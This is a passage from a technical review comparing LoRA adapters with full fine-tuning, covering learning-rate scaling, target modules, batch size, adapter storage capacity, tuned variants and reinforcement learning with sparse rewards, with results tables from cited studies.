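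Chen and colleagues then reversed the usual initialization, giving B the random values and A the zeros, and replaced 1/r with a constant. Their analysis now gave 1/n, as for full fine-tuning. In most of their experiments, including Llama-3.2-1B on Tulu3 and Qwen2.5-3B on reasoning data, the best learning rates for the two methods roughly agreed. The tenfold ratio therefore applies to a common LoRA set-up, and experimenters who change that set-up can't rely on it. With the usual initialization but a constant in place of 1/r, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate. Many people set α to a multiple of the rank, which also makes the scaling factor constant, so when they compare ranks at one learning rate, they also change how far that rate is from the best one.

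Chen and colleagues' theory also implies that the ratio should grow like √n, while Schulman found no growth. These results barely conflict, because √n grows by a factor of only 1.6 between hidden sizes of 2,048 and 5,120, a difference that a coarse sweep could easily miss.

A larger disagreement comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) of Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. Across nine models, they found that the best learning rate was near 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of about 33. The learning-rate schedule may explain some of the disagreement, because they let the rate decay during each run and Schulman held it constant. When they repeated some LoRA runs on Qwen3-8B with a constant rate, 0.001 did 0.045 nats worse than before, while 0.0003 did about as well as before. That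 lower rate is ten times their best rate for full fine-tuning, though they didn't repeat the full fine-tuning runs with a constant rate.

### What a wrong learning rate costs

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, on mathematics with a rank-128 adapter. These are some of the accuracies they measured, in per cent, each averaged over three runs:

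| Batch size | Learning rate 0.000063 | 0.0002 | 0.00063 | 0.0011 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 128 | 11.4 | 15.9 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 17.0 |

At batch size 64, using a tenth of the best learning rate cut accuracy from 20.5 to 13.2 per cent. Thinking Machines Lab warns in its *LoRA Primer* that people often make this mistake by keeping their old learning rate when they move code from full fine-tuning to LoRA. In an alignment experiment, this would produce an undertrained adapter, and finding little off-target behaviour in it would be almost no evidence about LoRA itself.

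Careless tuning is common. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each of ten methods, the methods' best scores were within one or two percentage points of one another, and plain LoRA was competitive with the more elaborate variants.

Even when the two learning rates are in the right ratio, most of an apparent difference between the methods can come from setting both rates wrong, because the error can hurt one method more. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA and full fine-tuning on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, using an encoder, a model that labels text but doesn't generate it. The learning rates chosen in advance were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, as the tenfold rule recommends. At those rates full fine-tuning scored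 higher, and ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. A sweep then found that the best rate for each method was a quarter of the chosen one, so the ratio was still ten. Using the chosen rates had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

### Adapters on every layer

Schulman compared adapters on the attention matrices alone, on the MLP matrices alone, and on both. Attention-only adapters did much worse than MLP-only adapters, and using both did no better than using MLP adapters alone. Size doesn't explain the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 MLP adapter reached a lower loss than a rank-256 attention adapter, even though the MLP adapter has slightly fewer trainable weights (0.24 billion versus 0.25 billion).

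The result also held for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. Schulman gave every expert its own adapter and divided the rank by eight, the number of experts that handle each token. He saw the same pattern on a small set of reasoning examples, where capacity was probably not the limit.

Hu and colleagues' original recipe, which puts adapters only on the attention weights, therefore performs worst. An alignment experiment that used it doesn't show how well-configured LoRA would have performed.

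Schulman's tentative explanation uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, a tool for predicting the effect of a small amount of training. For each token i in its context, let g_i be the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to all the trainable weights. A small step of plain gradient descent on token j moves the weights by η g_j. This changes the log-probability of token i by about

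η g_i · g_j = η K(i, j).

The kernel K is the table of all these dot products. It shows how much training on any one token raises or lowers the probability of any other. Two methods with the same kernel will learn the same things from the same data, as long as the weights move too little to change the gradients.

Each dot product is a sum over all the trainable weights, so the MLP matrices, which have the most weights, contribute most to it. An attention-only adapter leaves them out, so its kernel differs from that of full fine-tuning. With adapters on every layer, LoRA's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning, according to work by Malladi and colleagues that Schulman cites.

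This is surprising at first, since a new adapter can use only r random directions of the gradient. But random projections roughly preserve dot products. For a single matrix and a single position in the text, the full gradient is the product of an input vector x and an output-side vector δ, which gives

K(i, j) = (δ_i · δ_j)(x_i · x_j).

On LoRA's first step only B changes, and the corresponding kernel is

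K(i, j) ∝ (δ_i · δ_j)(Ax_i · Ax_j).

With r random rows in A, the dot product Ax_i · Ax_j is proportional to x_i · x_j, with a typical error of about 1/√r times the product of the two vectors' lengths. This error is 25 per cent at rank 16 and 6 per cent at rank 256, and some of it averages out over the model's many matrices. An adapter can therefore lose most of each gradient and still keep most of the information about which examples are similar.

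The kernel argument is the only part of Schulman's case that bears on off-target behaviour, because i can be a token in any context, including a conversation unrelated to the training data. But the approximation is weakest for unrelated inputs, where x_i · x_j is close to zero and the projection error is not, so the error can be larger than the effect. The argument also covers only small changes made by plain gradient descent, so it can't rule out the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found, which rank among the largest terms in the finished matrix.

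### Large batches

The batch size is the number of examples that the optimizer averages over before each step. On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, Schulman found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size increased. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. The gap persisted with larger batches, and a higher rank didn't close it. He thinks the likely cause is that a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix, at least on this dataset.

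LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached their lowest loss with small batches, so careful experimenters may seldom run into LoRA's large-batch penalty. In its guide, Hugging Face says Schulman recommends batch sizes below 32, but his article contains no such cut-off.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, argue against the advice that smaller batches are always better. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics problems, sweeping the learning rate at each batch size, and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. That size hardly depended on the rank but did depend on the amount of data, with larger datasets tolerating larger batches. They compared LoRA with two of its variants but not with full fine-tuning, so their results don't settle whether large batches hurt LoRA more.

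The Gemma-3-1B accuracies show how easily a learning-rate problem can look like a batch-size problem. At a fixed learning rate of 0.0002, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 lowers accuracy from 20.0 to 15.9 per cent. With the best learning rate for each batch size, accuracy stays at about 20 per cent. Schulman swept the learning rate in every condition, so a poorly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the gap he found.

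### The low-regret regime

Schulman uses the term "low-regret regime" for the range in which LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning. He gives two conditions:

- The adapter covers all layers, especially the MLP or expert layers, which hold most of the weights.
- The adapter has enough capacity, meaning that its trainable weights exceed the amount of information to be learned, which one can estimate from the size of the dataset.

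If the first condition holds, LoRA learns like full fine-tuning until it approaches its capacity limit. Schulman believes most fine-tuning after pretraining falls within this regime. His list doesn't include the batch-size penalty, but in practice LoRA also needs a moderate batch size and a tuned learning rate to match full fine-tuning.

The information in a real dataset is hard to measure, so people use a rule of thumb. The University of Virginia course uses one from the Tinker documentation, which says the adapter should have at least as many trainable weights as there are tokens in the training answers. Adapters easily meet this standard on small alignment datasets. For example, 6,000 answers of 300 tokens each contain 1.8 million tokens, and even a rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 2.75 million weights.

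### Repeating the supervised experiments

Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training, so it matters whether others get the same results. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, repeats the work at small scale with Qwen3-4B and 6,400 training examples. LoRA matched full fine-tuning, and its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did best at somewhat lower learning rates. Hugging Face also claims a reproduction in its guide, which includes a recipe for supervised training but presents results only from reinforcement learning.

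Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) reports training Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes, using 1,000 to 30,000 examples of commercial data. Another model graded the notes on five pass-or-fail criteria. With 1,000 examples, nearly all LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning scored about the same, around 1.7 or 1.8 out of 5. With 30,000, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, while rank 8 and above still scored about as well as full fine-tuning. This is the pattern Schulman describes, and it appears in the quality of the model's writing as well as in loss. However, clinical notes follow a template, and Baseten suspects that a more varied task, such as mathematical proof, would need a much higher rank.

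O'Neill and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models, from 1 to 8 billion, on four customer datasets. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. The LoRA adapters had rank 64 and covered all the linear layers, and each method had its own learning-rate sweep. Testing the nine models on each dataset at two batch sizes gave 72 matched pairs of LoRA and full fine-tuning results.

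Full fine-tuning reached a loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 pairs. The pairs share datasets and models, so they aren't 72 independent tests, but if the methods were equal, LoRA should have reached the lower loss in some of them. The gap was very small, though, with LoRA achieving a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untrained model. At standard settings, the average gap was 0.008 nats for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.003 for the largest, too small to see on most plots of loss. On a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, the two methods came within 0.002 to 0.016 nats of each other. LoRA therefore came close to full fine-tuning but did not quite match it, at least at rank 64.

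Whether such small gaps matter depends on how closely loss tracks behaviour. Baseten reported in 2025 that small differences in final loss had sometimes led to significant differences in task performance. O'Neill and colleagues tested the connection on two 8-billion-parameter models, using another model to judge the answers. Among runs that shared a model, dataset and training method, those with lower loss tended to produce better answers. This pattern did not hold between model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss on some tasks than Qwen models of similar size but scored worse. In long training runs, loss on unseen examples rose after about two passes through the data, while judged quality held steady or improved. Because LoRA and full fine-tuning are different training methods, equal loss between them is weaker evidence of equal behaviour than it would be between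 two runs of the same method.

O'Neill and colleagues therefore also compared the judged scores directly, in runs of up to eight passes. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the trained task, with a clear lead on one of the four datasets. The judges used the same criteria that had shaped the training data, so the scores still measure target performance.

They tested one ability outside the training task, using IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions such as limits on length or format. Both methods damaged this ability by similar amounts, and more passes through the training data generally did more damage. A fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 after two passes through customer-support data and 0.34 after eight. The similar losses count against LoRA's reputation for forgetting less, and are some evidence that the two methods can match in forgetting as well as in learning. But ignoring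 a word limit is a different fault from giving harmful advice, and none of these supervised comparisons tested for harmful advice.

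## Whether the supervised gap comes from capacity or from tuning

The two cases conflict mainly over instruction data. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA's largest deficits after training on billions of tokens of raw text, where Schulman would also expect an adapter to run out of capacity. On about 110,000 programming questions and answers, adapters of rank 16 and 64 also fell well short of full fine-tuning, although Schulman's argument suggests that they should have enough capacity for most datasets of this kind.

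An adapter can perform worse than full fine-tuning because it has too few weights to store the information in the training data, or because the experimenter chose poor training settings. A rough calculation is enough to test the first explanation.

### How many bits a weight can store

The usual estimate of a language model's storage capacity, 2 bits per weight, comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They invented people with random birthdays, employers and home towns, trained models from scratch on the biographies, and calculated the least information a model must hold to recall the facts as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues later got about 3.6 bits, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026)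 combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4.

Those figures describe whole models. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters directly. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token then carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits and a sequence carries 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. If the trained model gives a sequence x the probability P(x), an ideal compressor using the model needs −log₂ P(x) bits to write it down, so the model has stored

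max(0, 704 + log₂ P(x))

bits about it. Tan and colleagues added this up over all the sequences, checked that a larger dataset hardly raised the total, and divided by the number of trainable weights. These are their results for a tiny model with 2.2 million weights:

| Training method | Trainable weights | Bits per weight after 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
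| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

Two bits per weight is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for an adapter on every layer, but it is too high for some attention-only adapters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model, Tan and colleagues measured 2.27 bits per weight for an MLP adapter and 0.53 for an attention adapter of about the same size. Rank-1 adapters on all layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per weight, and these values were still rising when training stopped.

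### Three datasets and three adapters

Comparing a dataset with an adapter also requires the dataset's size in bits. Its description length is the number of bits needed to write it down for someone who already has the model. The total loss over the first pass, measured in bits, gives an estimate. This is the sum of −log₂ P over all tokens, using the model's predictions before it trains on each token. For text that a pretrained model already predicts fairly well, 1 bit per token (0.69 nats) is a reasonable round figure, though it varies with the model and the data.

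The table below gives rough estimates based on published model dimensions and token counts. They assume adapters on every matrix in the Transformer blocks.

| Training data | Information at 1 bit per token | Adapter | Trainable weights | Room at 2 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens of raw code | 20 billion bits | Rank 256 on Llama-2-7B | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits |
| 110,000 programming questions and answers (73 million tokens) | 73 million bits | Rank 16 on Llama-2-7B | 40 million | 80 million bits |
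| 6,000 completions of 300 tokens (1.8 million tokens) | 1.8 million bits | Rank 1 on Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 million | 5.2 million bits |

The raw code is about sixteen times larger than the adapter's capacity, but that doesn't by itself explain why LoRA fell behind. By the same measure, all 6.7 billion weights of Llama-2-7B can store only about 13 billion bits, so full fine-tuning couldn't have memorised the code either, even by erasing everything the model already knew. It still learned more than LoRA did, so a model evidently doesn't need to memorise its training data to score well on programming problems.

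Rank 16 is borderline for the programming questions. Rank 64 has more than four times the capacity it needs for them, yet after four passes Biderman and colleagues measured 0.417 for rank 64 and 0.470 for full fine-tuning. Their mathematics questions total 103 million tokens, which should be more than rank 16 can hold, but rank 16 came closer to full fine-tuning on mathematics (0.580 against 0.642 after four passes) than on code (0.358 against 0.470). The estimate therefore wrongly predicts a larger gap on mathematics than on code. This is probably partly because GPT-3.5 produced the mathematics questions by rewriting a smaller set, so they contain far less than 1 bit of new information per token. Biderman and colleagues also suggest that mathematics problems in English are closer than code to the model's pretraining data.

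A rank-1 adapter has nearly three times the capacity needed to memorise every completion in the small alignment dataset. If adapters of rank 1, 8 and 32 trained on that dataset differ in off-target behaviour, a lack of capacity can't be the reason. The difference must come from how the training went, such as a learning rate that suits one rank better than another, or from which of many possible solutions each adapter found. It would be premature to say that the behaviour needs a high rank without retuning the learning rate at each rank.

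This conclusion depends on the target modules. A rank-1 adapter on the attention matrices alone has about 850,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B, and at 0.53 bits each it could store only a quarter of the dataset. An adapter on a single MLP matrix has 18,432 weights and can store roughly 37,000 bits, about 2 per cent of what is needed to memorise the completions. If an adapter that small still produces the behaviour, the behaviour must take very little information to store.

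### What the storage estimate leaves out

Description length overstates how much a model must learn to generalise. Much of the information in a written answer only specifies which of several equally good phrasings was used, and a model can learn to write correct or faulty code without remembering those choices. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same mathematics questions with a rank-8 adapter, which can hold at most 42 million bits. Its accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent when they increased the data from 100,000 questions to all 395,000, or roughly 100 million tokens.

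Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a model with random weights. At first these stored little, because the random model's outputs were too weak to make any token very likely. With one extra trainable number to scale the outputs, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, slightly more than the same adapter on a pretrained model. The random model would be unlikely to learn programming from a few thousand examples, so the capacity to store data is separate from the ability to learn from it.

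The estimate also doesn't account for how fast an adapter learns. Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits per weight, while a fine-tuning run may show the model each example once or twice. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how far a practical run can fall short of the theoretical limit. They trained adapters on made-up phone books of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and tested whether the model could recall the numbers exactly. Recall dropped as the phone book grew, and dropped sooner at lower ranks, which looks like the adapter running out of capacity.

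The training setup is a likelier bottleneck than the adapter's capacity. Even if every token were random, 20,000 tokens from Llama's vocabulary would hold 340,000 bits, while a rank-2 adapter on every block matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has room for about 10 million. An attention-only adapter would have less room, but still enough. Back and colleagues themselves describe the limit as one that holds "under a fixed training setup". In another test, with a phone book of 64,000 tokens, they divided a fixed number of trainable weights among many small adapters and trained each on its own part of the book. Recall stayed high when the right adapter was switched on for each question, whereas a single adapter with the same total number of weights had already saturated.

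The form of the data also made a large difference. When Back and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on recent research papers, converting the papers into questions and answers raised the graded score from 3.2 to 5.9.

In the raw-code runs, LoRA also fell behind before it could have reached its capacity. After 1 billion tokens, Biderman and colleagues measured HumanEval scores of 0.141, 0.141 and 0.143 for LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and 0.172 for full fine-tuning. Rank 256 had learned no more than rank 16, although it has sixteen times the capacity and had not yet filled it.

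### What tuning does to the gaps

Researchers have proposed dozens of LoRA variants, many meant to close the gap with full fine-tuning, and have often reported large gains. The DoRA paper, for instance, reported a gain of 37.2 per cent on common-sense reasoning. These claims are a useful test of the tuning explanation, because a variant that repairs a real weakness in LoRA should still outperform plain LoRA after experimenters tune both.

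He et al. tested 20 variants in more than 3,000 runs. In their main text-generation experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 with eight learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. At the lowest rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1 per cent on GSM8K, about eleven points above plain LoRA's 52.8. At 0.0001, the best variant led plain LoRA by less than a tenth of a point, 75.59 to 75.51. They explain that LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it can learn at a rate too low for plain LoRA to learn much. On programming problems, only two variants beat plain LoRA, and only marginally. They used a single random seed, so such small differences mean little, but the disappearance of an eleven-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

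Lee and colleagues found that tuned variants scored similarly at rank 128 across several models. On mathematics, the gap between the best and worst of ten methods was 0.84 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B. With five methods, it was 0.43 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B. On code, the five methods were within 1.75 points of each other for Llama-2-7B. The order of the methods also changed with adapter rank. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks and led by up to 0.33 at high ones.

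The methods need different learning rates because, by a standard result in optimization, the best rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Lee and colleagues estimated λ at the start of training and found it about ten times higher for PiSSA than for plain LoRA, and on Qwen3-0.6B PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower. A comparison at one shared rate will therefore favour whichever method that rate suits. The earlier finding that PiSSA forgot the most in 39 comparisons at equal learning rates may be partly due to those rates being too high for it.

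Both studies compare adapters with one another, so they can't show that a tuned adapter catches up with full fine-tuning. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, tuned both methods, sweeping learning rates, schedules and five ranks from 8 to 128. They trained three small models to assert false facts, to answer multiple-choice medical questions, and to turn plain-English requests into SQL, a database query language. These are the best scores, in per cent:

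| Task | Model | Full fine-tuning | Best LoRA (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Gemma-3-1B | 65.50 | 60.77 (16) |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.95 | 70.78 (128) |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.54 | 70.85 (128) |
| Medical questions | Gemma-3-1B | 42.15 | 46.19 (128) |
| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.39 | 57.66 (128) |
| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-3B | 59.55 | 61.85 (128) |
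| SQL | Gemma-3-1B | 72.76 | 71.93 (16) |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.81 | 74.39 (32) |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06 | 75.23 (8) |

After tuning, no general gap remains here, but full fine-tuning kept a lead of four to six points on false facts. That matters for alignment experiments that plant a false belief in a model. Limited adapter capacity is again a poor explanation. If it were the cause, each increase in rank should have raised the score, but on Qwen2.5-3B the false-facts score was 70.56 at rank 8, 61.32 at rank 32 and 70.85 at rank 128.

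Tang and colleagues also tested whether a low-rank update could hold what full fine-tuning had learned. They took the fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and replaced the change in each matrix with its closest rank-128 approximation. The false-facts score fell by 4.92 points, to about the level of the rank-128 adapter. But compressing a finished update is evidently different from training a low-rank one. The same approximation removed a larger share of the SQL model's gain from training (14.7 per cent against 8.5), yet a trained adapter nearly matched full fine-tuning on SQL. The drop on false facts therefore may not show that rank limits what an adapter can learn. Tang and colleagues suggest that the low-rank constraint may discard directions that matter to the task or send training along a worse path, but their measurements can't separate the two. The scores are single estimates, and differences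 of about six points between neighbouring ranks on false facts suggest considerable noise.

### What makes a comparison unfair

Five flaws recur in comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning. The 2024 experiments by Biderman and colleagues avoided some of them:

| Flaw | Likely effect | Biderman and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Using full fine-tuning's learning rate for LoRA | Undertrains the adapter | Avoided on instruction data, but both methods used 0.00001 on raw code |
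| Putting adapters on attention matrices only | Weakens LoRA at a given size | Avoided, with adapters on every block matrix |
| Changing α along with the rank | Shifts the best learning rate from one rank to the next | Present, with α at twice the rank |
| Training with one random seed | Can make a chance difference look real | Present, with one run per condition |
| Choosing settings on the test set | Inflates scores, especially for a method with more settings to try | Present for both methods |

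The learning rate on raw code is the most serious of these. When Biderman and colleagues swept learning rates on instruction data, LoRA's best rate was ten times full fine-tuning's on code and twenty times on mathematics. LoRA was also more sensitive to the choice of rate. No other rate on their grid brought it within 10 per cent of its best score, while full fine-tuning had two such alternatives on code and three on mathematics. Yet they trained LoRA at the same rate as full fine-tuning on raw code, and at only four times the rate on raw mathematics. These choices may not be wrong, because the best rate may be lower for a run of 20 billion tokens than for two passes through a small dataset. But the largest gaps in the paper come from the runs where LoRA's learning rate is most in doubt.

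Biderman and colleagues' choice of α is harder to judge. They keep α/r constant, so by Chen and colleagues' rule the best learning rate should halve when the rank quadruples. On instruction data, they did halve the rate at rank 256, because training had become unstable, but they used the same rate for ranks 16 and 64. They defend their choice of α with a sweep at rank 256 on the programming questions, where an α of 512 beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate. Schulman got good results at high rank with α fixed at 32. The choice of optimizer may account for some of the disagreement, since Schulman used Adam and Biderman and colleagues used Lion.

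Chance probably doesn't explain the main results. On HumanEval, full fine-tuning was ahead at every checkpoint, although the final gap of 0.039 on raw code would mean little by itself, since a score near 0.25 on 164 problems has a sampling error of about 0.03. On GSM8K, the gap on raw mathematics was 0.09, and the sampling error with 1,319 test questions is nearer 0.01. Choosing settings on the test set can't explain LoRA's deficit either, because LoRA's best score could be picked from three ranks, while full fine-tuning had only one configuration.

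On raw code, higher ranks steadily widened their lead over lower ones after the first billion tokens, which could reflect either a capacity limit or a learning rate that was too low. With α/r constant, a higher rank makes each update larger, so if the rate was too low for every adapter, rank 256 would be closest to its best setting and would learn fastest. Capacity probably explains some of the effect, since Schulman swept the learning rate at every rank and still saw low ranks fall behind in long runs. Without a similar sweep on billions of tokens of raw text, we can't tell how much of LoRA's deficit on such text comes from limited capacity and how much from its learning rate.

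## How much adapter capacity reinforcement learning needs

In supervised training, the model gets information from every token of every answer. Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer, however long, so it should need much less adapter capacity. Schulman makes the stronger claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning even at rank 1 with policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models.

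In policy-gradient training, the model (the "policy") writes several answers to the same problem, and a grader scores each one, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting the group's average score from an answer's own score gives its advantage, which is positive for answers that did better than the rest of the group. Training then changes the weights θ by roughly

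Δθ ∝ Σ Adv(τ) · ∇ log p_θ(τ),

where τ is an answer and p_θ(τ) is the probability that the model gives it. If every answer to a problem gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The best-known method of this kind is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and most of the experiments in this section use it or a close relative.

### Rank 1 on mathematics problems

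Schulman first trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. He chose Llama because the pretraining data of the Qwen models is known to improve their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning has added. He swept the learning rate for full fine-tuning and for each LoRA rank. Full fine-tuning and LoRA at every rank, down to rank 1, reached the same best reward within the noise of reinforcement learning. LoRA also came close to its best reward over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did. As in supervised training, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices.

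He then trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder collection, and cut answers off at 8,192 tokens to save time. With each method at its best learning rate, the learning curves for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at different ranks were almost identical. He saw similar agreement on held-out problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Under both methods, the models' reasoning grew longer during training, and the models began to backtrack and check their work. The grader rewarded only correct answers, so this is some evidence that the two methods find similar ways of earning the reward. But these habits are very close to the trained task, because checking work helps the models get the right answer.

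### One bit per answer

Schulman had expected this result from an argument about information. Call one problem, one answer and one score an episode, and let R be the reward function, which the model doesn't know and has to learn about from its scores. The update from one episode is

G = S · Adv, with S = ∇ log p_θ(τ).

The model writes its answer before the grader scores it. Given everything that has happened in training so far, S therefore contains no information about R. Any information about R has to enter the update through the advantage, which is a single number. In symbols, if I(X; R) is the number of bits that X reveals about R, and H is the entropy, or average information content, of a quantity, then

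I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv),

with every term conditional on the training history. The first step holds because G is computed from S and the advantage, and a computation can't add information. The equality holds because S alone reveals nothing about R. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits, which is 1 bit when there are two. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the answer.

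The real figure is often lower. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a right-or-wrong score carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and nothing at all if the model always fails.

In the MATH experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At 1 bit per answer, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights and can store around 17 times as many bits, by the usual estimate of 2 bits per weight. Supervised training on the same number of answers would supply 320 million bits, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and 1 bit per token.

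Schulman applies the same calculation to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, which makes 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits of information. A low-rank adapter on a model of that size has more weights than that, so he predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result, though he didn't test this.

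### What reinforcement learning stores

The argument limits only how much information about the reward an update can contain. It implies little about the size or shape of the change to the weights. In full fine-tuning, S has billions of entries and depends on which answers the model happened to write, so an update can be large and full of accidental detail while containing less than one bit of information about the reward.

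Tan and colleagues measured how much information adapters store about their particular training examples. They trained rank-4 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, making three passes over 2,000 prompts. Both methods reached at least about 94 per cent accuracy on three-digit addition. For each adapter, they measured how much better it predicted its training answers than comparable unseen answers. They then subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, adapters stored about 193 bits about their training examples with supervised fine-tuning and about 57 with GRPO. GRPO can store an answer that the model already produces often, because each reward then reinforces the complete answer.

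They got a very different result for answers that the model rarely produces. They planted random codes in the training data, such as a two-digit code for a made-up user, which the model could learn only from training. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 per cent of that in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses were right.

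Alignment experiments that use reinforcement learning to give a model a flaw are limited in practice because the grader can't reward a flaw that never appears in the model's own answers. Tan and colleagues tested only an adapter, but this problem comes from the sampling, so full fine-tuning should have it too.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the number of trainable weights far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix and trains only a few coefficients that say how to recombine them:

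W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the v's, and many weight matrices can share the same v's. Morris and colleagues swept the learning rate at each adapter size and averaged the results over three seeds.

Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning with the same parameter counts reached only 83 and 84 per cent. At one bit per answer, the GRPO run's 90,000 episodes could provide up to 90,000 bits of reward information. The 13 parameters hold only 208 bits at 16 bits each, so the task evidently required far less information than the reward could provide.

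On harder mathematics, the number of weights needed depended on the model. Scores are percentages averaged over six tests, and those for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from an earlier project.

| Trainable weights | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
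| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2 | 59.5 |

The instruction-tuned model had almost nothing to gain from training more than a few hundred weights, but with 100,000 trained weights the mathematics model was still 4.5 points short of full fine-tuning.

Morris and colleagues suspect that the models already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed their style, for example by making answers longer. Their baselines support this. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76 per cent on GSM8K in one set-up and 88.2 in another, so much of the gain from 13 trained weights may come from a change as simple as the format of the answer. Llama models also needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. These results show how few weights it can take to bring out an ability, but they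 are weak evidence about how much capacity reinforcement learning would need to teach a model something new, and they cover only mathematics.

### Denser feedback

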